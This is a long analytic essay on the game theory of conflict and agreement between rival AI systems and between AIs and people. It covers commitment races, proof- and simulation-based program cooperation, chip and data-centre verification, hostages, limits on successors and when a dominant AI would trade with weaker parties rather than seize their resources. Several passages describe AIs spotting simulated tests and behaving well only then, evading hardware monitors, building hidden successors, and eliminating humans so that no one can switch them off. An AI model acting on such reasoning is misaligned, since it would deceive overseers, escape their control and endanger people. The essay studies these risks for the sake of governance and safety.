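Many of these problems arise because the parties can't make binding promises, but the ability to make binding threats can also cause war. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and would each get 0.4 of the prize from war. If A visibly binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.59, B has to choose between 0.41 and war, so it gives in. B would like to do the same to A, so each has a reason to bind itself quickly, perhaps before it has thought carefully or found out what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. If both bind themselves to demand 0.59, they cannot avoid war.

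Suppose they choose at the same moment whether to make this commitment, and split the prize evenly if neither does. Let r be the probability that the other party commits. Committing is worth

0.59(1 − r) + 0.4r,

and not committing is worth

0.5(1 − r) + 0.41r.

Committing is better whenever r is below 0.9. If the two AIs reason in the same way and nothing singles out one of them to give in, the only equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 0.9. They then go to war 81% of the time, and each expects about 0.42 instead of the 0.5 from an even split.

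Smaller demands are less dangerous. If the commitment is to demand 0.55, each AI commits half the time and they fight 25% of the time. In practice, the AIs could also choose among many possible demands, or wait to see what the other does.

B could protect itself by adopting a policy of never giving in to such demands. A would then gain nothing by making one, as long as it learned of the policy before committing. But B's policy is also a commitment, so B has the same reason as A to commit early, and the two will fight if A has already committed to its demand.

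Clifton and colleagues think that better methods of inspection and commitment would not fully solve this problem, because AIs will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Making threats more credible could even increase the losses from conflict by encouraging AIs to threaten more often. One partial remedy is a series of fallback commitments, in which the AIs move to a second bargaining procedure if their original demands are incompatible, and to a third if the second fails.

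An AI might also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its goals to make its promises and threats more effective, or to resist blackmail. For this to work, others would have to see at least part of its new goals. An AI that had made itself prefer war to any share below 0.59 would not be bluffing when it threatened to fight if offered less.

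Training could produce a milder version of this without anyone choosing it. If developers select AIs for how well they score relative to their opponents, an AI may learn to harm an opponent even when doing so also harms itself. Suppose each of two evenly matched AIs values a result at its own share minus half its rival's share. The range of shares that both prefer to war then narrows from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53, so a small disagreement about the odds of winning could prevent a deal. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it saw no loss in going to war, but even a little spite makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

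### Different standards of fairness

Two AIs can make incompatible demands even if neither is trying to exploit the other. When the odds are even and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3, as in an earlier example, Nash's rule gives A 0.6 of the prize. Suppose A considers this fair, but B thinks they should split the prize equally. Either division is better for both than war, which is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. But if each refuses less than it considers fair, they still fight.

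Stastny and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in AIs that learn by playing games. Methods for teaching AIs to cooperate work well when there is one obvious cooperative outcome, but can fail when there are several and each AI has learned to insist on a different one. They propose training AIs that can follow more than one standard of fairness, depending on whom they are dealing with. But an AI that accepts other standards too readily is easy to exploit.

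People often avoid such disputes by settling on an option that stands out to everyone, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would share too few focal points to keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

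In human wars, coastlines, national borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians have helped enemies coordinate on limits to the fighting. An AI fighting humans may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect by sparing theirs. This argument is weaker for two AIs with similar data centres and power plants, which could, for example, agree to spare each other's power plants. They might still disagree about whether to divide resources equally, in proportion to military strength or by Nash's bargaining solution.

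### Refusing some unfair offers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise between always accepting an unfair offer and always refusing it. An AI should accept with a probability just low enough that the other party gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. If B demands a share d, its fair share by A's standard is f, and it would get w from war, A should accept with a probability slightly below

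(f − w) / (d − w).

In the example, A thinks B's fair share is 0.4, and B would get 0.2 from war. If B demands 0.5, A accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time, so B expects just under 0.4, which is less than it would get by accepting the share A considers fair. If B demands only 0.42, A accepts about 91% of the time. Under this rule, B gains nothing from large demands, and small disagreements rarely lead to war.

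The rule also leaves A better off than always refusing. When B demands half, A expects about 0.47 under the rule and 0.4 if it always fights. A would get 0.5 by always accepting, but B would then have no reason to demand only half.

A substantial risk of war remains if B sincerely believes it deserves half and will not lower its demand. The rule also deters B only if B knows A will follow it. Whenever the random draw requires A to refuse, A would do better to break the rule and accept. A therefore needs some way to bind itself, or enough future dealings with others to make a reputation for refusing worthwhile.

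### Making failed bargains less destructive

Rivals could also accept that bargaining may fail and try to make failure less destructive. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties' representatives bargain that leaves each party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. The parties can agree to such a change without first agreeing on what is fair or predicting who would get the better deal.

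Suppose two evenly matched AIs are bargaining over a prize worth 1, and each expects 0.4 from war. They might agree to draw lots for the whole prize if negotiations break down, giving each an expected 0.5. But if a breakdown is less painful, both could demand more, making breakdowns more common. So they also instruct their negotiators to bargain as if a breakdown still meant war. The negotiators make the same demands and fail just as often, but a failure no longer destroys anything. If negotiations would have failed 30% of the time, each AI gains 0.03 on average.

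Under a related proposal, called a surrogate goal, developers would design an AI to respond to threats of some harmless action, such as running simulations of clouds, as if they were threats against something people value. An enemy that carried out such a threat would waste some computing power but hurt no one. The enemy has to believe the harmless threat will work just as well, or it will go back to threatening real harm.

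Clifton and colleagues note that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version requires AIs that are very good at disclosing information and making commitments. The AIs in the example would have to show that their negotiators really treated the lottery like war, and the loser would have to hand over the prize. Such methods could help AIs that already have reliable ways to trust each other, but would do less for new rivals that lack them.

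Developers might make conflict less likely by deciding, before their AIs have to negotiate, how those AIs should reason about threats and commitments. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AIs faithful to their developers' goals could still fail disastrously at bargaining, and that developers could not safely leave the problem to the AIs. A more capable successor might understand the problem better, but it could inherit a commitment that an earlier version made in haste.

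## What makes an agreement hold without an outside enforcer

Two AIs that agree on a division could still break the agreement, and no court would enforce it. Rolling Dai's ten-sided die would spare A and B the losses of a war, but A would attack anyway if it lost the roll, which raises B's risk of conquest from 0.9 to 0.99. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. A then expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from attacking after a lost roll. B expects 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 if it fights at once and only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 if it agrees to roll, so it refuses, and they fight.

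A could offer B a tenth of the prize to surrender, but whoever acts first has to trust the other. Dai points out that A could take the payment back once it controlled B. If A paid in advance, B could keep both the payment and its army.

A simple split works better. If war is worth 0.85 of the prize to A and 0.05 to B, both prefer a split in which A holds 0.9 and B keeps 0.1 along with all its weapons. But the split holds only while B stays as strong as it was, and that is doubtful if the prize consists of chips and power plants.

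AIs that neither merge nor build a common enforcer need some other reason to trust each other. They might fear retaliation, or read each other well enough to know what the other will do.

### Retaliation

Suppose that in each round A and B can keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3. If one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, each gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

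If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if a party is impatient or thinks the relationship may end soon. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats in every later round, which economists call the grim strategy. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, so keeping the agreement is at least as good when

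3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheater gets 5 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79. With ten unseen rounds, δ must be at least 0.93. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how heavily a party discounts the future over the time the other takes to notice. An AI that discounted by only 1% a year would keep this agreement even if its cheating would go unnoticed for 68 years.

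The threat also has to be believable, which depends on how the victim would retaliate. Under tit for tat, each party copies what the other did in the previous round. After a single act of cheating, the parties would alternate between getting 5 and 0 forever, averaging 2.5 each. A patient victim would rather forgive and go back to 3. In this example, δ must be at least 2/3 to deter cheating but at most 2/3 for the victim to want to retaliate, so tit for tat works only if δ is exactly 2/3. Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that this sensitivity seems to rule out tit for tat as a reasonable solution. The grim strategy avoids the problem, because once both are cheating neither gains by stopping alone. But under the grim strategy, one alarm ends cooperation permanently, even if the alarm is false. If a faulty sensor raised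 a false alarm in 1% of rounds, the agreement would last 100 rounds on average.

Both strategies work only if the parties don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, each will cheat in that round, since no punishment can follow. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this result as the Chainstore Paradox. Two AIs could face a similar problem if both knew when one of them would become unbeatable.

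### Cheating that could end the game

The calculations so far assume that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that cheating gives the cheater permanent dominance with probability q, and that dominance is worth 10 a round. If the attempt fails, both get 1 in each later round, as before. Keeping the agreement is now at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [10q + (1 − q)],

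or, rearranged,

q ≤ (4δ − 2)/(9δ).

At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds only if q is below about 0.20. This limit rises to 0.22 at δ = 0.99 and approaches 2/9 as δ approaches 1. Greater patience cannot make the agreement hold once q reaches 2/9, because a more patient AI cares more about both the punishment and the endless reward for winning.

A harsher punishment helps only a little. If a failed attempt left the cheater with nothing forever, the limit for a very patient AI would rise from 2/9 to 3/10. The value of winning matters much more. If dominance were worth 100 a round, a chance of success just over 2% would make cheating worthwhile. An AI with preferences like the ones Drexler assumes already gets most of what it wants from sharing, so dominance might be worth only 3.3 a round to it. The agreement would then survive any chance of success below about 87%.

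The limit must hold in every round, because a cheater can wait for the best moment to cheat. Retaliation can therefore support agreements about trade, or about resources that would not decide a war. An agreement about weapons or AI research needs something that keeps q low.

### Programs that read one another

A promise can depend on what the other party has promised. A shop makes this kind of promise when it offers to match a competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such offers can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price, because no one gains customers by undercutting. Legal contracts also commit each party only if the other commits, but courts enforce them.

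Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how programs could do the same without a court. Each player hands in a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both hand in a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs above, each player gets 3. A player who hands in anything else faces a program that cheats, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching programs, so they cooperate even though they play only once. The limit of 2/9 doesn't apply, because no one has to wait for a breach before responding.

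Tennenholtz also proved more generally that readable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this example, each player can guarantee itself 1. Two programs could therefore sustain a deal in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40% of the time, which gives A an average of 4.2 and B an average of 1.2. Because programs can sustain many different deals, the parties still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

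An exact match is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other cheat, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour. Two AIs built by different companies would never pass such a test.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that bases its choice on how its opponent will behave instead of on the text of the opponent's program. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise cheats. As long as the rules of proof are sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that cheats it.

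The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the matter. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find it, thereby prove that the other would cooperate, and cooperate too, making the statement true. This argument can be carried out within the proof system itself, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate. They can do so even if they are written in different programming languages.

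FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 5 by cheating. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and describe a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but cheats programs that always cooperate. A PrudentBot would therefore cheat an AI that was not visibly willing to retaliate.

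The 2014 results concern programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that check only proofs up to a given length. Two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In several talks, Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the programs would cheat.

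A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cheat seems more generous and never exploits anyone, but it does worse. Two such programs cheat each other, by the same argument as before applied to the statement "both cheat". If there were a proof of that statement, each program would find it and cheat, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof. Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions that applies equally to AIs. Two parties may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to expect betrayal. If they let each other see their inner workings without first changing how they make decisions, they could start betraying each other.

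Being able to read all of a program's code is not always enough to predict what it will do. No one yet knows what happens when the generous program meets a limited FairBot, even though each is only a few lines long and fully visible. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the FairBot cheats and the generous program cooperates, but they list the question among ten open problems.

Searching for proofs can also be very slow. If the program simply tries every string of text, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The parties can avoid most of this work by agreeing beforehand on which proof to try first. They also don't need to be certain that the other will cooperate. In one variant, each program cooperates with probability r if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least r. At r = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time, which would be acceptable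 for many kinds of trade but alarming if cheating meant an all-out attack.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do. If each program simply simulates the other, they never finish, because each simulation contains another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates through the ε chance, and every level above copies it.

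A smaller ε lowers the risk of being exploited but requires more simulations. At ε = 0.05, the programs run through 19 nested simulations on average, and an opponent that always cheats meets a cooperator 5% of the time. At ε = 0.01, the risk falls to 1%, but the average rises to 99 simulations. With the payoffs above, even the 5% risk gives an opponent no reason to cheat, because always cheating earns it only 1.2 instead of 3. If exploiting the program once would bring permanent dominance worth 100 a round, a 5% risk would be too high.

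*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that rely on proof can cooperate with programs that rely on simulation, so two AIs would not have to agree on one method first.

Simulation-based agreements are harder to sustain among more than two parties. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05, the tenth level alone would contain about 600. A program may also be unable to tell whom to punish, because if it sees B cheat in a simulation, B may be breaking the deal or punishing C. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems for programs that share a source of random numbers. Without one, no simulation-based method can sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's programs could.

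### Reading a neural network

These results concern short programs written for others to read. Today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about what a large one will do may be difficult or impossible. Critch and colleagues make the same point about tangled code written by humans. A FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so it would defect against an AI that no one can analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Researchers have begun to study learning agents that respond to one another's code, as in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), but this work is far from proving what a superhuman AI will do with its weapons.

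A rival can simulate an AI without understanding its network, but the simulated AI must behave as the real one would. Cooper and colleagues build their programs so that a simulated program cannot tell it is in a simulation. A superhuman AI might well be able to tell from clues, such as a date it could not confirm or a rival that reacted too simply, and it could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Simulation would also give the rival a working copy of the AI, on which it could try thousands of offers to find the worst deal the AI would accept.

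Each AI might get around these problems by putting a short, readable program between itself and its weapons. The rival could then prove things about the program and ignore the network behind it. This would work only if the AI had no other route to the weapons, and an AI that could persuade people or hack computers would probably find one.

### Is the system on show the one that will act?

Even a perfectly readable program proves little if its owner puts a different program in charge of its forces. Some chips already contain part of a solution, a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that produces a signed record of the code it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains how such a record could let an outsider confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. It also finds that AI companies offer very little of this. Google and Amazon have the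 underlying technology but do not make it available to users of their main AI services, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. The paper estimates that companies could adapt the existing technology within two or three years if a regulator required it.

The owner of a data centre can also declare which model it ran on which inputs, and an inspector can then choose some of these computations to rerun. Small rounding differences between runs have made this harder, since an owner could blame them for any mismatch or use them to hide a message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern AI software gives exactly repeatable results if the inspector knows details such as the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing together. A single wrong bit would then be evidence of cheating.

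Both methods show a rival what has already run, but not whether the same model will be in charge tomorrow, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the agreement did. The signed record is also only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. If A designed the chip, B has to worry about a hidden flaw that lets A forge the signature.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

Most research on verifying agreements about AI concerns states watching each other, but AIs would face much the same task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner says they are and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

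Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors such as power meters, which show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site could have done
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

Each method could in principle be enough by itself, and a cheat would have to defeat all those in use. It will probably be possible to circumvent the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need the least new technology, which helps states. But a data centre that AIs run by themselves has no staff to interview, so rival AIs would depend mainly on the methods that are not ready.

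Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finding that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment. The two reports are compatible, since much depends on what the parties want to check. Counting chips is far easier than proving what each chip computed. Relying on the owner's word is easier still, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

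The hardest problem may be finding equipment that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique can guarantee that a chip is secure against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer could hide a flaw in the silicon at the atomic level or swap a component during packaging, and no one could repair the chip afterwards.

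Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that avoids the problem. It sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes. The owner stores the data and must later submit any piece the inspector asks for to a secure facility, which checks it without revealing it. A passive optical splitter lets the owner confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, so neither can use them to send a hidden message.

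The inspector can check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, k checks will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large secret training run but poor at detecting one short message, such as the design of a cyberweapon. The device also does nothing about hidden data centres. It catches forbidden results as they leave a site, but it doesn't prevent the forbidden work. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

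Other proposals would add a monitoring device to each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor that shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and records what the chip does. By accounting for all the chip's computing, it could even show that the chip had not done certain things. If someone broke into the case, the processor would erase its secret keys, blowing its own fuses if necessary. This design still needs research before rivals could rely on it, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists specifications for hardware that could withstand a well-funded state as work still to do. Superhuman AIs would presumably be better than any state at both breaking into such hardware and designing it, and no one knows which ability would matter more.

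Doubt alone can ruin an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that monitoring may fail just because the parties think someone could be evading it. They could then demand to see everything the chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is easy to verify, but the parties would lose everything the chips were producing, and an AI that agreed to it would be switching off part of itself.

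### Small steps

Better monitoring shortens the delay before retaliation. The parties can also structure the deal so that neither can ever gain much by cheating. Suppose A and B each own 100 units of a good, and each unit is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the other party. If they swap everything, each gains 100. But if they swap it all in a single exchange, a party that takes delivery and sends nothing gains 300.

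Now suppose they swap a quarter of what remains at each step and stop for good if either fails to deliver. At the first step, a cheat gets 25 units worth 75. Continuing honestly is worth 100. The proportions are the same at every later step, so cheating never pays. In general, if a unit costs its owner c and is worth v to the other party, the share they swap at each step should be less than

(v − c)/v,

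which here is one third. After ten steps of a quarter each, less than 6% is left to swap. There is no final step at which both would cheat, at least until the units become too small to divide.

This works well for ordinary goods but less well for disarmament, where the last steps are the most dangerous. Hiding 20 weapons adds only 2% to a cheater's strength when each side has 1,000, but doubles it when each side has 20. Monitoring therefore has to become much more accurate as the numbers fall.

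Small steps do not solve Dai's problem of the purchased surrender either. A could hand over resources gradually as B disarmed, but each step would make it easier for A to take everything back. B would need to receive something A could never recover. If Millidge is right that defence has the advantage in space, probes already on their way to a distant galaxy might meet that requirement.

### Hostages

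Each party could also give the other the power to destroy something it values. Medieval rulers did this by handing over relatives as hostages, and an AI might do it by placing a large chip factory within easy reach of its rival's missiles.

The hostage has to be worth more to its owner than the owner would gain from a breach. In the die example, A expects 0.85 from attacking after it loses the roll. If B could destroy something that A valued at 0.9, A would have no reason to attack. But B must be able to carry out the threat during a war. If A's attack disables B nine times out of ten, A's expected loss is only 0.09, so A attacks anyway. To deter A, the hostage would have to be worth more than 8.5, which is over eight times the whole prize.

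B could use a mechanism that destroys the hostage unless B keeps sending a signal. But a fault could then destroy the hostage, and B could threaten to stop the signal unless A conceded more. Hostages therefore suit parties of similar strength, neither of which could free its own hostage by attacking first. A much stronger party would gain little from offering one, unless it wanted the weaker party's trust.

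### Limits on successors

All these arrangements bind only the AIs that make them. An AI that expected to keep its promise could still build a successor that had promised nothing, or one so capable that the old balance of power no longer mattered. Building a successor in secret is probably the most dangerous breach, and in the model of cheating above it raises q.

The parties could require every successor to inherit the agreement, but they would have to read each successor to be sure that it had. They could instead restrict the building of successors. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it. They expect a halt might have to last for decades. Their aim is to protect people from AI, but rival AIs could use much of the same machinery on each other.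 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes the idea of requiring several parties to approve a large training run before the chips will start it, which would give each rival a veto.

Such limits work only if training a successor takes a lot of hardware. Suppose a dangerous training run takes three months on 10,000 chips, and a cheat can hide 500. The same run would take five years on the hidden chips. With a method ten times as efficient, it would take six months. The limits would have to become stricter as methods improved, but the rivals might not know how far each other's methods had improved.

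A halt would also keep the odds of victory steady, so a simple split could last, but it would stop progress that both sides want. An AI that expects to gain more from its next version is less likely to accept a halt and more tempted to break one.

The table lists each device with what it requires and how it fails.

| Device | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Patient parties, fairly quick detection and no known end | One breach wins outright, or a false alarm ends cooperation |
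| Programs that match exactly | Identical, readable code | Any trivial difference leads to cheating |
| Programs that search for proofs | Code simple enough to prove things about | The other system is a neural network no one can analyse |
| Programs that simulate each other | A working copy of the other system that cannot recognise a simulation | The copy behaves well only when it suspects a test |
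| Proof of which system is running | Chips both sides trust, or exact reruns | A hidden flaw forges the record, or the owner changes systems later |
| Monitored data centres | Knowledge of where the chips are and tamper-resistant equipment | Hidden sites, or forbidden results too small for sampling to catch |
| Small steps | Goods the parties can divide and no single decisive step | The last steps shift the balance of power |
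| Hostages | Something worth more than a breach, which the holder can still destroy during an attack | A first strike frees it, or the holder uses it for extortion |
| Limits on successors | Training that needs many visible chips | Better methods make a small hidden site sufficient |

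## When a dominant system still gains from a deal

Most devices that bind rivals in advance depend on the weaker side's ability to retaliate, inspect or refuse. A system that is far enough ahead may have no rival that can do any of these. The basic model still applies, but the weaker side gets very little under it.

A accepts any deal that gives it more than p − cA, its chance of winning a war minus what the war would cost it. The largest share that B can obtain is therefore

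1 − p + cA,

which is B's chance of winning plus the cost it can impose on A. With p = 0.95 and cA = 0.02, that is 0.07. B will probably get less. If war would leave B with nothing, B prefers any share to fighting, and Nash's rule gives it half the maximum, or 0.035.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Largest share for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
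| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein compares conflict at this extreme to people stepping on anthills.

A tiny share of an enormous prize could still be enough to live on, but A also has to consider what B might do with it. If B might build a new rival, A will have to keep watch. Let s be B's share and g the cost of guarding against B, both as fractions of the prize. A then gains from a deal if

s + g < (1 − p) + cA + t + r + k.

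Here t is what A would gain by trading with B, r is the goodwill A would lose elsewhere by destroying B, and k is the value A places on B's survival. In the third row of the table, a guarding cost of 0.0003 would rule out any deal unless t, r or k made up the difference.

A dominant system, A, has no need to negotiate with a weaker system, B, if five conditions hold: A is almost certain to win a conflict, it would lose almost nothing by fighting, B can offer nothing that A could not obtain more easily by force, A has nobody else to fear or impress, and A does not care what happens to B. Every argument for expecting a dominant system to make a deal depends on at least one of these conditions being false.

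### Trade against seizure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade could keep the peace between people and AIs with different goals. Under present law, an AI company owns its systems and can switch off or reprogram one whose goals it dislikes. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. A treaty against mutual destruction would not help, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

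Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would be better off. If either side destroyed the other, it would lose the chance to make billions more such bargains.

An AI that did every job better than people might still want to trade with them because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specializing in the work where it compares best with the other. Yudkowsky (2024), in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the principle and illustrates it with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each wants 30 hot dogs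 and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours alone and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. But suppose Sylvania's land would save it three hours, and conquest would take the equivalent of one. Freedonia would then do better to take the land. Comparative advantage shows how two parties should divide their work if both go on existing, but not that the stronger one gains by letting the other exist. Yudkowsky points out that people sent horses to glue factories once the animals' work was no longer worth their hay.

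Let T be A's gain from trade, R the value of B's resources in A's hands and S the cost of seizing them. Trade survives only if

T > R − S.

Suppose A gains 3 units a year from trading with B. Seizing B's land and power plants would use up 100 units once and bring A 10 units a year. Over ten years, A would gain 30 units from trade and nothing, on net, from seizure. Over twenty years, it would gain 60 from trade and 100 from seizure. Seizure becomes the better choice if A looks more than about 14 years ahead. If trade brought in 12 units a year instead, seizure would never be better than trade.

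The gains from trade become large over the long run, as Salib and Goldstein emphasise, but the gains from holding someone else's land accumulate over the same period. A long future therefore favours peace only if trade yields more each year than the seized land would. If the land yields more, a patient AI has more reason to attack than an impatient one.

The gain from trade might well be larger early on. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI could still depend on human labour if robotics had not advanced far enough, and an AI that needed people to run its power stations would lose a lot by killing them. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for much longer than many expect, because an AI's own time might be worth too much to spend on lesser tasks. They mainly consider AIs of roughly human ability, which would suffer heavy losses if they tried to seize resources. A dominant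 system could seize resources with smaller losses and make better use of them.

Yudkowsky would find it odd if people could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce itself. He compares hoping to buy that sunlight to hoping to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to get $77 of enjoyment from the Oreo and also be unable to buy one for less elsewhere.

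A could also take most of B's resources and still trade for B's work, provided the work was worth more than B's upkeep. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so everyone alive needs 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food and keeping people warm would take more. Even so, trade could protect people's lives after it stopped protecting their property.

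It might protect a weaker AI less than it protected people. If A captured B's weights, A could run copies of B on its own chips and would have no reason to pay for their work. B would need to sell something A could not copy, or be able to erase itself before A captured its weights.

### How sure can a system be that it would win?

By Yudkowsky's figures, a system that captured the Sun's whole output would give up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. If sparing people required giving up nothing else, the system would have a reason to spare them even if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything in a war. To rule out a risk that small, it would need evidence about as strong as 31 heads in a row would be against a coin being fair. It is unlikely to get that evidence from an opponent that may have hidden weapons or copies of itself.

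But doubt about victory protects B only if A considers attacking riskier than living alongside B. Suppose A has a 99.9% chance of winning if it attacks now, but thinks that if it leaves B alone, there is a 1% chance that B or something B builds will eventually destroy it. Waiting is then ten times as risky as attacking. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that wants to preserve itself might eliminate people entirely, because nothing else would guarantee that they could never switch it off.

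A might reduce both risks by disarming B and leaving it alive. For example, A could take control of the chip factories and let people keep their farms and cities. This is a plausible choice for a cautious system. Once B is harmless, however, doubt about winning no longer gives A a reason to spare it.

A might also become more certain over time, so it could agree to a generous truce now and reopen the terms once it was stronger. B can get more than a truce only if further research and growth would not remove A's doubts.

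### Reputation with later rivals

A system that has beaten everyone it knows of may still meet others. People might build a new AI in secret, or the system might encounter an alien civilisation as it spreads through space. If these later powers learn how it treated weaker parties, it may have a reason to treat those parties well.

The incentive is strongest when A expects to face a series of rivals and wants them to surrender. Suppose there are ten rivals, and A would lose 0.02 of the prize by fighting and defeating each one but only 0.001 by sparing it. If good treatment of the first persuades the other nine to surrender without a fight, A gives up 0.01 to spare all ten and avoids losing 0.18 in fighting, so it has good reason to keep its word to the first. After the tenth has surrendered, though, A no longer needs its reputation unless it thinks it may face another rival.

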